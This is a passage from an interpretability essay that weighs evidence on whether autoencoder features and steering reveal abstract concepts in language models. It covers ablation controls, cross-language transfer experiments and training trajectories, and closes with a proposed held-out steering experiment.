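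On Llama 3.1 8B, with pushes of similar size, subtracting three features broke 5 of 24 practical answers, subtracting one broke 3 of 24, and random directions broke none of 120. The advantage over random directions held up better than the advantage of three features over one, which could easily be chance.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the Qwen features are jointly necessary for "grounded composition", meaning that the model needs them to fill a fluent text with sensible content. I think the experiment doesn't support a claim this strong. A feature for philosophy of mind is presumably almost off in a recipe for soup, so setting it to zero would change almost nothing. Subtracting a fixed amount of its direction instead creates a large negative value. The experiment shows that later layers are sensitive to this combination of directions, but not that the model relies on the three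 features when it writes recipes.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoided extreme strengths by removing features only where they were already active. They used Gemma 2 2B and three autoencoders for its layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For a given feature, they collected up to 64 contexts, removed the feature in each, and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed.

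They then asked whether these changes resembled one another. If $v_i$ is the change in context $i$, rescaled to length 1, the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

The agreement measure equals 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same proportions, and about 0 if the changes are unrelated. When agreement was low, the researchers looked for weaker patterns, such as changes that all lay within a few dimensions.

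Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. The first came from a test about facts, in which the right features should change the model's answer from France to Japan when it is asked which country Paris is in. The second came from tasks in which the model had to perform an operation on whatever the prompt contained, such as copying a word, translating one, or applying an invented rule like "every storpist is a stopin". They kept the features active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The table adds up the counts from the three autoencoders and leaves out fact features with too little data. It counts an operation feature once per task for which it was selected.

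| Effect of removing the feature | Operations | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Change within a few dimensions | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Diffuse, or no pattern they could define | 233 (97%) | 8,549 (80%) |
| Other patterns | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |

Features tied to facts were more regular only in that their effects more often stayed within a few dimensions. A single consistent effect was rare in both groups. Removing a feature always subtracts the same decoder direction, by an amount that depends on the feature's strength, so these differences must arise in the later layers.

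### One operation with many outputs

This suggests that most of these features don't correspond to stable concepts. If removing a supposed France feature changes the output in unrelated ways across prompts, we can't predict much from calling it a France feature. The problem is most serious for the fact features, because France is the same country in every prompt. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on grammar and phrasing, so removing the feature might favour another country in one sentence and another language in the next. That would explain effects with a few dimensions better than the 80% with no clear pattern.

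For features that perform operations, abstraction may predict effects that vary with the context. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word, and removing it lowers the correct word's score by 1. If the only possible words are "apple" and "car", the change is $(-1, 0)$ when the model should copy "apple" and $(0, -1)$ when it should copy "car". These changes are at right angles, so their agreement is 0. If we instead list the correct word's change first, both become $(-1, 0)$ and their agreement is 1. The feature does the same thing in both cases, but the first measurement can't detect this. Similarly, the Othello model's representation of the board looked disorderly until researchers framed the question differently.

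The way Hoang and colleagues selected the operation features makes varying effects even less surprising. A feature that is active on 90% of copying examples, regardless of which word is being copied, is unlikely to promote any particular word.

They also have some direct evidence that these features matter. They ablated all the selected features for a task together, keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and tested the model on examples it had previously answered correctly. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of arbitrary words. Removing nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. On the invented rules, accuracy fell to 17.9% after removing 20 features from another autoencoder, compared with 92.1% after removing the comparison sets. Removing the selected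 features lowered accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, although in one case the difference was under 3 percentage points.

These are ordinary prompts and the researchers added nothing, so this is much better evidence of normal use than Golden Gate Claude. It still doesn't show that the features represent copying or rule-following. Some of them were selected for several tasks, and a feature that only signals that an answer should come next would also be active nearly every time and damage every task when removed. Researchers could check this by removing the copying features during a task that also requires a short answer but no copying. They could also repeat the agreement measurement relative to the correct answer, as in the example with "apple" and "car". If the effects still looked unrelated, the abstract-operations explanation would be much less convincing.

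### Untrained networks

A different kind of control tests whether the same methods find "concepts" where there are none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. Another language model labelled a sample of features from each, then used the labels to judge which tokens activated the features.

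In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Even without training, a random network processes the same token in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds to one word, and a label naming that word will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token new random numbers, the labels became nearly useless.

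In the control, a feature that is always on for "bridge" can get an excellent label score even though the network is untrained, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned abstract concepts.

The comparison with random networks doesn't undermine evidence that a feature responds to many different expressions of a concept. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks, features kept responding to only one or a few tokens. We also have no reason to expect a feature in a random network to respond to both a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and its name in Japanese. The comparison doesn't bear directly on steering either, because an untrained model produces nonsense whichever feature researchers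 amplify.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they set every decoder direction at random, froze it, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to stay fairly close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

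Researchers tested the autoencoders on causal editing, which is close to steering. They learned which features to transfer from the activation for "Tokyo" to the one for "Paris" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score combines success at changing the country with success at leaving everything else alone. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74, those with fixed random directions 0.57 to 0.62, and those with soft-frozen directions up to 0.78.

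The soft-frozen result sounds devastating, but those directions aren't really random. If a direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, the part it has learned can have length

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

In Gemma 2 2B, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with something in the model, roughly 30 times the typical value for random directions. I put more weight on the fully random version, which did worse than ordinary training.

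Even so, 0.57 to 0.62 is high for random directions. The test lets researchers choose from more than 70,000 features and transfer as many as they need. Enough random directions can combine to approximate almost any change. A successful edit therefore shows that the model contains separable information about countries and languages, but not that the autoencoder has found the directions in which the model stores it. The control is harder to apply to Golden Gate Claude, where Anthropic amplified a single feature it had already identified from text. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of autoencoders.

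### Whether single features are the model's units

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they captured about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of their features.

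A dictionary can also split up something that the model represents more simply. Suppose a model has separate directions for three operations (finding an antonym, finding a synonym and translating) and for three languages. Six features would be enough, but an antonym task in French would then need two active features. A single feature for French antonyms would have a lower sparsity penalty, just as the "short" feature did when it absorbed "starts with s". An autoencoder with enough features would therefore do better to learn all nine combinations. Researchers would find nine features, each specific to one language, and might wrongly conclude that the model had no general way of finding antonyms.

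Some parts of a computation may have no recognisable subject. For example, a model writing a numbered list might track how many items remain, and a feature for this would be active on texts about cooking, law and football. Its top-activating examples would look unrelated, and an automatic label would probably describe something they happened to share. The model might also follow a rule without representing it anywhere, as a simple calculator adds without containing a description of addition. Amplifying single features could never reveal such a rule, however general it was.

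If the model's units are groups of features, or curved regions like the circle of weekdays, then steering one feature moves only part of a unit. That would explain several puzzling results, including the need for abnormal steering strengths and the lack of consistent effects in Gemma. But there are other explanations, and it is too easy to claim after an experiment fails that the real unit is something else. Removing whole groups of features, as Hoang and colleagues did, is more useful because they chose the groups by a fixed rule before testing them.

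### Whether steering can settle the dispute

Critics can therefore argue that steering alone will never show whether a model has abstract concepts, because a success may come from a hidden pathway and a failure may come from the autoencoder. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, illustrate the first problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and confirmed that the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she", and the researchers altered an activation to reverse the choice. By switching the planted pathways off, they could tell which successes had depended on them.

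Liu and Chen found that keeping altered activations close to natural ones doesn't reliably avoid the problem. On the pronoun task, they scored how well distance to the nearest natural activation picked out the false successes. Guessing would score 0.5, and distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the real successes were.

Methods that search for a direction with the desired effect were especially prone to working through the planted pathways. When those pathways used individual neurons in unusual ways, 81–100% of one such method's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through them. This is a good reason to distrust directions trained to steer, like the one that did well in AxBench. Ordinary autoencoder features are probably safer in this respect, because their training rewards reconstruction regardless of what the model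 will write.

Liu and Chen also provide the best reply to the critics. They looked for the same problem in unmodified models by forcing later neurons back into their usual ranges and checking whether the intervention still produced the same answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside those ranges. Hidden pathways are possible but seem to be rare in these models. If that holds more generally, a specific, coherent steering result is decent evidence of a normal mechanism, particularly if ablation supports it.

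I find this reply fairly convincing for small models, with three reservations. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the verb task depended on unusual activity when the search excluded the main directions in which activations vary. That restriction makes false successes more likely, but the contrast with Pythia is still large. The check can also miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is new. Finally, Liu and Chen didn't test autoencoder features, let alone features set to ten times their maximum.

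The reply also addresses only part of the criticism. A model that blends similar training cases has normal mechanisms too, and it would use its features to find those cases. Ablating the bridge feature would make either this model or one with an abstract concept worse at writing about the bridge. Evidence of normal use therefore counts against the idea that steering is an artefact, but it supports abstraction over interpolation only when the two predict different effects. Lindsey and colleagues' antonym experiment came closer to testing such a difference than Golden Gate Claude did, because a change taken from an English prompt had to produce the right word in Chinese. That experiment also used steering, so the critics' complaint is really about the simplest kind of steering, in which researchers amplify one feature and read the result.

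## Do the model's abstractions extend to cases absent from its training data?

Most steering demonstrations can't distinguish abstraction from interpolation, because they use concepts so common in the training text that a model could produce the same results by blending similar passages. A better test would require the model to use a concept in a context for which its training text contained no examples of that concept.

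Scherbakov and colleagues ran a weaker test, in which they left a language out when calculating their concept vectors. The models had already been trained on a great deal of text in that language, presumably including text about honesty and deception, so the result doesn't show that a model can use a concept in a language when its training text in that language never included the concept. To test that, researchers have to control what the model itself has learned. They can teach a finished model an invented word or algorithm, or train a small model on text they wrote themselves.

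### Invented nouns

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two invented nouns, "wug" and "wugs", to models that accept pictures as well as text. The models saw each noun as a single new token rather than its spelling, so they couldn't use a final "s" to tell which one was plural. Each token's embedding started at a random point around the average embedding of 28 singular nouns and their plurals. The researchers then trained only these two embeddings.

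In one condition, only the pictures showed which noun was plural. "Wug" appeared with a picture of one imaginary creature and "wugs" with a picture of two, and the captions were otherwise identical ("Look at the wugs"). The other condition had no pictures, and the wording showed which noun was plural, as in "several wugs". The model then had to choose the right verb form in new sentences such as "The tiny wug jumps", some of which had up to three distracting nouns before the verb.

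After learning from pictures, the smaller model chose the right verb 74.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It scored 67.4% when the pictures showed a different creature and 69.5% when they showed pink blobs. Both models beat chance in both conditions but did noticeably worse than with real nouns. In the picture condition, the model had processed no sentence showing whether "wugs" takes "jump" or "jumps", so it can't have learned the answer from the words around the noun.

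The experiment also tested steering. Before they added the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra used real nouns to find what controls the choice of verb inside the model. They tried four methods:

- Difference-in-means gave a direction from singular to plural.
- A linear probe gave another such direction.
- Distributed alignment search trained a direction specifically to reverse the verb.
- Attribution patching picked out individual neurons with large estimated effects, so that the researchers could swap their values between singular and plural sentences.

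They then applied the same interventions to sentences about the new nouns. For a singular sentence, they scored each intervention by

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

where $p$ is a word's probability before the intervention and $p'$ its probability afterwards. If "is" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and "are" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is $\ln(8 \times 3) \approx 3.2$. An intervention with no effect scores 0.

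Scores for the new nouns were generally above zero with all four methods, and they broadly followed the results for real nouns. Studdiford and Misra found no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text. So a direction they found using words like "dog" and "dogs" also worked on a noun the model learned later.

We would expect this result if the model has an abstract category of plural nouns. Interpolation could also explain it, because training moved the new embeddings towards those of real nouns with the same number. Once "wugs" is close to "dogs", a model that blends similar cases will treat the two alike. These models also use the same embedding to read a token and to produce it, so teaching a model to produce "wugs" for a picture of two creatures may be enough to give the word a plural embedding. That would make the transfer easier than it looks.

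Even so, the experiment counts against the view that a model has to learn separately which verb forms go with each noun. Its main limit is that only the word was new. The model had already learned the difference between singular and plural, one of the most common in English, from millions of other sentences. The interventions also used whole groups of neurons, or directions fitted to labelled sentences, rather than single features. Such directions may combine many features.

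### One program, moved to another language

Algorithms can be new in a way that plurals can't. In the October 2026 experiments in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, researchers showed a model one short program, followed by an instruction to write the same function. At each of the instruction's 39 tokens, the model stored numbers for attention to read later. The researchers copied these numbers into a second prompt with the same instruction but no program. They named the language they wanted only after this, so the model couldn't have prepared the copied state for that language.

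They used ten programming languages and four algorithms with made-up names. Two are ordinary exercises, and the other two are arbitrary enough to have no common name. The table shows each algorithm's output for 3373 and how often Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open models, then wrote a program that passed all six tests.

| Algorithm | Result for 3373 | State from one program | Average of states from several languages |
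|---|---|---|---|
| Largest digit minus smallest | 4 | 87 of 87 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of different digits | 2 | 80 of 81 | 10 of 10 |
| Add 1 to every digit, then sum | 20 | 42 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| The same, counting each different digit once | 12 | 54 of 64 | 1 of 10 |

Without the copied state, the model never produced the right program, and random noise of the same size didn't help. The model also wasn't simply copying text. When the researchers asked for the original language and showed the model the example, it reproduced the example exactly in 39 of 40 cases. With only the copied state, it wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 cases, none identical to the example. But RWKV-7, a recurrent model that carries everything forward in one running state, reproduced the example in 35 of 40 cases, so its state may contain something closer to a copy.

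Across four models, 93–100% of these transfers succeeded, but these rates overstate how often the method works, because the researchers moved a state only if it had already worked with the example hidden. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 177 of the 360 combinations of algorithm and languages qualified, so the method worked for about half of them. The researchers also chose three of the four models because they were the best of 26 at writing programs after losing access to the instructions. Related edits at the same place largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, which may store the information elsewhere.

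The zero in the last column may be the most informative result. Averaging the states for "add 1 to every digit, then sum" across several languages led Gemma-4-31B to write a program in all ten target languages that kept the familiar digit sum but left out the unusual step of adding 1. This could happen if the model represents a digit sum similarly across languages but represents the extra step differently depending on the program it read. The result isn't a general rule, since the average worked in at least nine of ten languages in the other three models.

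Another experiment was closer to ordinary steering. To find an edit for "double the result", for example, the researchers subtracted the state for a function from the state for its doubled version. They averaged this difference over several functions and added it to the state for another one. They calculated each edit without using the target function, its programming language or the wording of its prompt. With these edits, RWKV-7 wrote a correct program in 111 of 160 cases, but Gemma-4-31B did so in only 48 of 160. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the change was visible in the program but incorrect. The target functions were excluded only from the calculation of the edits, however, and the models may well have seen similar ones in training.

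To control what the models learned, the researchers fine-tuned them on nine examples of an invented algorithm, all in Python, and then asked for it in nine other languages. The stronger models could write it in several of those languages. An older model, Pythia-6.9B, learned the algorithm in Python but never produced it in another language, even one it otherwise knew. This kind of transfer evidently isn't automatic, and a model can learn a new procedure in a form tied to its examples.

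The invented algorithms all consist of familiar steps, such as going through the digits of a number, so a model could succeed by combining operations it already had. That ability is fairly abstract, but it falls short of acquiring a new concept. The edits also changed the stored numbers at dozens of positions, far more than one feature. They show that the model holds something reusable across programming languages, but a single feature might capture only a small part of it.

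### What models learn first

If a model's abstractions were only summaries of memorised examples, we might expect it to learn the examples before the abstractions. Jian and Manning (2026) tested this in *Humans and transformer LMs*, using 450 versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, saved during training. They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell" with verbs such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but people usually give things to a recipient and go to a place.

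For every pair of verbs, Jian and Manning measured how much the model's predictions for the next word differed. The two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. If the model learned verb by verb, verbs in the same class, such as "give" and "sell", should diverge before the classes separated. For two other classes, with verbs like "meet" and "spray", both changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning also built a comparison system that only counted which words accompanied each verb. In that system, verbs in the same class did diverge first, and they became similar only with more data.

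The model seems to have learned relative clauses ("the person that they spoke with") one class of verbs at a time. It learned them at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and at around step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

This is good evidence against a simple account in which models first store examples and later generalize from them, but much weaker evidence against interpolation. Some early generalization may just reflect a lack of detail. A kernel smoother whose similarity measure started very broad and gradually narrowed would also separate the classes first, because early on it would not distinguish "give" from "sell".

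Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used an artificial language to separate the two more precisely. The language has six categories of ten words each. Every sentence contains one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or end. The grammar allows 2 million sentences, and the researchers trained small transformers on half of them.

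They measured how many bits a model needs to encode a sentence, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the sentence. A model that has learned nothing needs $6\log_2 60 \approx 35.4$ bits. One that has learned the grammar, but not which sentences were in the training set, needs $\log_2 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 20.9$ bits. Using fewer bits than that on the training sentences requires some memorisation.

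Early in training, models of all three sizes improved as much on held-out sentences as on training sentences. The smallest model's performance stayed close to the level that the grammar alone would give. The largest then memorised the training sentences, and its predictions for held-out sentences became much worse. By the end, it gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than almost every held-out one.

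The design strongly favours this order of events. A model that memorised the training set and gave every other sentence a probability of zero would need $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits per sentence. Learning the grammar therefore saves about 14.5 bits per sentence, while memorising the training set as well saves only one more. Real training text contains a tiny share of all possible sentences, so memorising it could save far more. The largest model also saw each sentence about 128 times, which encourages memorisation later.

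In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models artificial embeddings from the line between the centres of two categories, where there were no real words. Early in training, the predictions changed smoothly from those suited to one category to those suited to the other, so the model could interpolate in a space it had organised by category. In the largest model, prolonged training destroyed this structure. Even the exact centre of a category stopped producing the right predictions, although real words from the category usually still did. This could matter for steering, which also moves a model to points that no training example produced. A model might handle every familiar instance of a category correctly and still respond badly to steering because the space between those instances is no longer organised by category.

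A model can predict well without storing a reusable representation in a particular place. The October study trained two kinds of small transformer on artificial programs, and both came very close to the best possible predictions. One kind could attend only to the latest eight positions. Editing its state after the prompt made it combine a chosen function with a chosen language in 99% of trials. The same edits worked in only 9% of trials for the other kind, which could look back at the whole prompt and so had less need to store a summary.

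These models are all small, and it is unclear how much of this applies to Claude. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged around step 1,000 in every run, but their positions in the network were less consistent. If other mechanisms behave similarly, the order in which models learn things may carry over from one model to another better than the location of any particular representation.

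### New proofs in mathematics

Open problems offer another test, since no training document contains the answer. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős, as OpenAI (2026) announced. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, with an exponent that approaches 1. The model proved that, for infinitely many $n$, some arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The proof replaces the number system behind Erdős's best arrangement with more complicated ones that have richer symmetries. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well, but their use in this problem was a great surprise.

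In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It isn't yet clear which this proof contains, because it is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that its ingredients look completely different from those of an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, which used many familiar ideas. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory.

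These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that models only recombine familiar answers. The unit distance proof does recombine familiar techniques, but so does much of human mathematics. Both results came from long chains of work, so they don't contradict Chollet's narrower claim about models that answer without reasoning at length. They also don't show what any one feature represents, since a feature labelled "prime numbers" might respond mostly to the word "prime".

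### Tracing a feature to its training text

Influence functions give researchers a more direct way to study the link between a feature and the training text. For one training example $z$ out of $n$, they estimate how much a quantity $q$ would change if the example had been missing:

$$\Delta q \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla q^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ describes how training on the example would change the model's weights, $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the training limits that change, and $\nabla q$ describes how the quantity depends on the weights.

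Suppose a "model" is a single number, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 by least squares. The best fit is the average, 3. The formula estimates that removing the 6 would lower the fit by 1, to 2. The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size. Such an estimate is hard to check for a language model, because finding the exact answer requires training the model again.

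In 2023, researchers used influence functions to study how large language models generalize. More recent methods trace parts of a model, as well as its outputs, to training data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method by Chen and colleagues that looks for the training origins of neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, and introduces another that traces a learned rule combining several features. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces directions that represent concepts, which is probably the closest of these to tracing a steering vector.

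Researchers could separately trace to training documents how strongly the bridge feature activates on a passage that describes the bridge without naming it, and how much the probability of a particular next word rises when they clamp the feature. The two sets of documents could differ. The feature might respond to the description because of varied texts about San Francisco, while its effect on the output might come mostly from pages that repeat the words "Golden Gate".

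Tracing could also provide the independent measure of similarity needed to test the interpolation reading. If a feature changed a French answer mainly because of French passages with similar wording, that would support interpolation between close cases. A shared concept would be the more natural description if the most influential documents were in English and had almost no wording in common with the answer. But when thousands of documents contain the same information, removing any one of them changes very little, so each has little influence. To find out whether the model needs French text about a concept, researchers would have to remove all of that text from the training data.

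### A held-out steering experiment

None of the experiments above withholds a concept from the model's training data in one language or domain and then tests the effect of amplifying a single feature for that concept there. Researchers could do this with a fairly small model trained from scratch on English and French. They would choose perhaps 200 concepts, such as lighthouses, and remove all French text about a random half of them, while keeping the English text about all of them.

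Removing the text would be the hardest part. Deleting every passage with the French word "phare" would miss descriptions that don't use it and remove passages about car headlights, which the word also means. The researchers would also have to remove dictionaries and translations that link the two languages. Training a second model with the two halves swapped would then let each concept serve as its own control.

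Next, they would train a sparse autoencoder, leaving the same French passages out of its training text. They would use only English text to choose one feature for each concept and a steering strength within that feature's ordinary range. If no strength in that range had an effect, they would choose the closest one that did. They would fix the features and strengths before looking at any French results. Finally, they would amplify each feature while the model answered unrelated questions in French.

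Researchers couldn't simply count the word "phare", because a model that had never read it used to mean "lighthouse" would be unlikely to produce it. A better test would be whether the model starts to write in French about a tower whose lamp guides ships. Researchers should count an English "lighthouse" in the middle of a French sentence separately, because a feature that only promotes the English word could cause that.

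The main result would be a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{effect of steering in French on withheld concepts}}{\text{effect of steering in French on the other concepts}}$$

The effect is the increase in the share of answers that express the concept. Suppose steering raises this share from 2% to 62% for ordinary concepts. If the share rises from 1% to 55% for withheld concepts, $R$ is 0.9, and French examples hardly matter. If it rises from 1% to only 7%, $R$ is 0.1, and the feature works mainly where the model has seen the concept before. Amplifying features for unrelated concepts equally strongly would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

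To explain a low ratio, it would also help to measure whether the feature activates on a new French description of a lighthouse, and whether the unsteered model can answer French questions about that description using facts it was given only in English. If the model can answer them but the feature stays off, the model transfers those facts to French without this feature. If the feature activates but amplifying it has no effect, it detects the concept in French without controlling what the model writes about it.

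An easier version could start from the fine-tuning experiment with invented algorithms. Researchers would teach a model an algorithm in Python only, train an autoencoder on the fine-tuned model, and look for a feature that activates for that algorithm but not for similar ones. They would then amplify that feature while the model wrote an unspecified function in Rust. The model might not form such a feature from only nine examples. The algorithm's steps would also have appeared in the training data in both languages, so success would be weaker evidence of abstraction than success with a concept that was absent in one of them.

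A high ratio in the full experiment would be hard to explain by blending passages with similar wording, because the training data would contain no French passages about the concept. Someone could still call it interpolation between English examples, but only by assuming that the model's measure of similarity ignores language. A low ratio would be less decisive, since the autoencoder might have split the concept into separate English and French parts. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with a contrastive vector computed from English text. If the vector worked in French and the single feature didn't, the model would have a concept that extends to new cases, and the feature would be only part of it.
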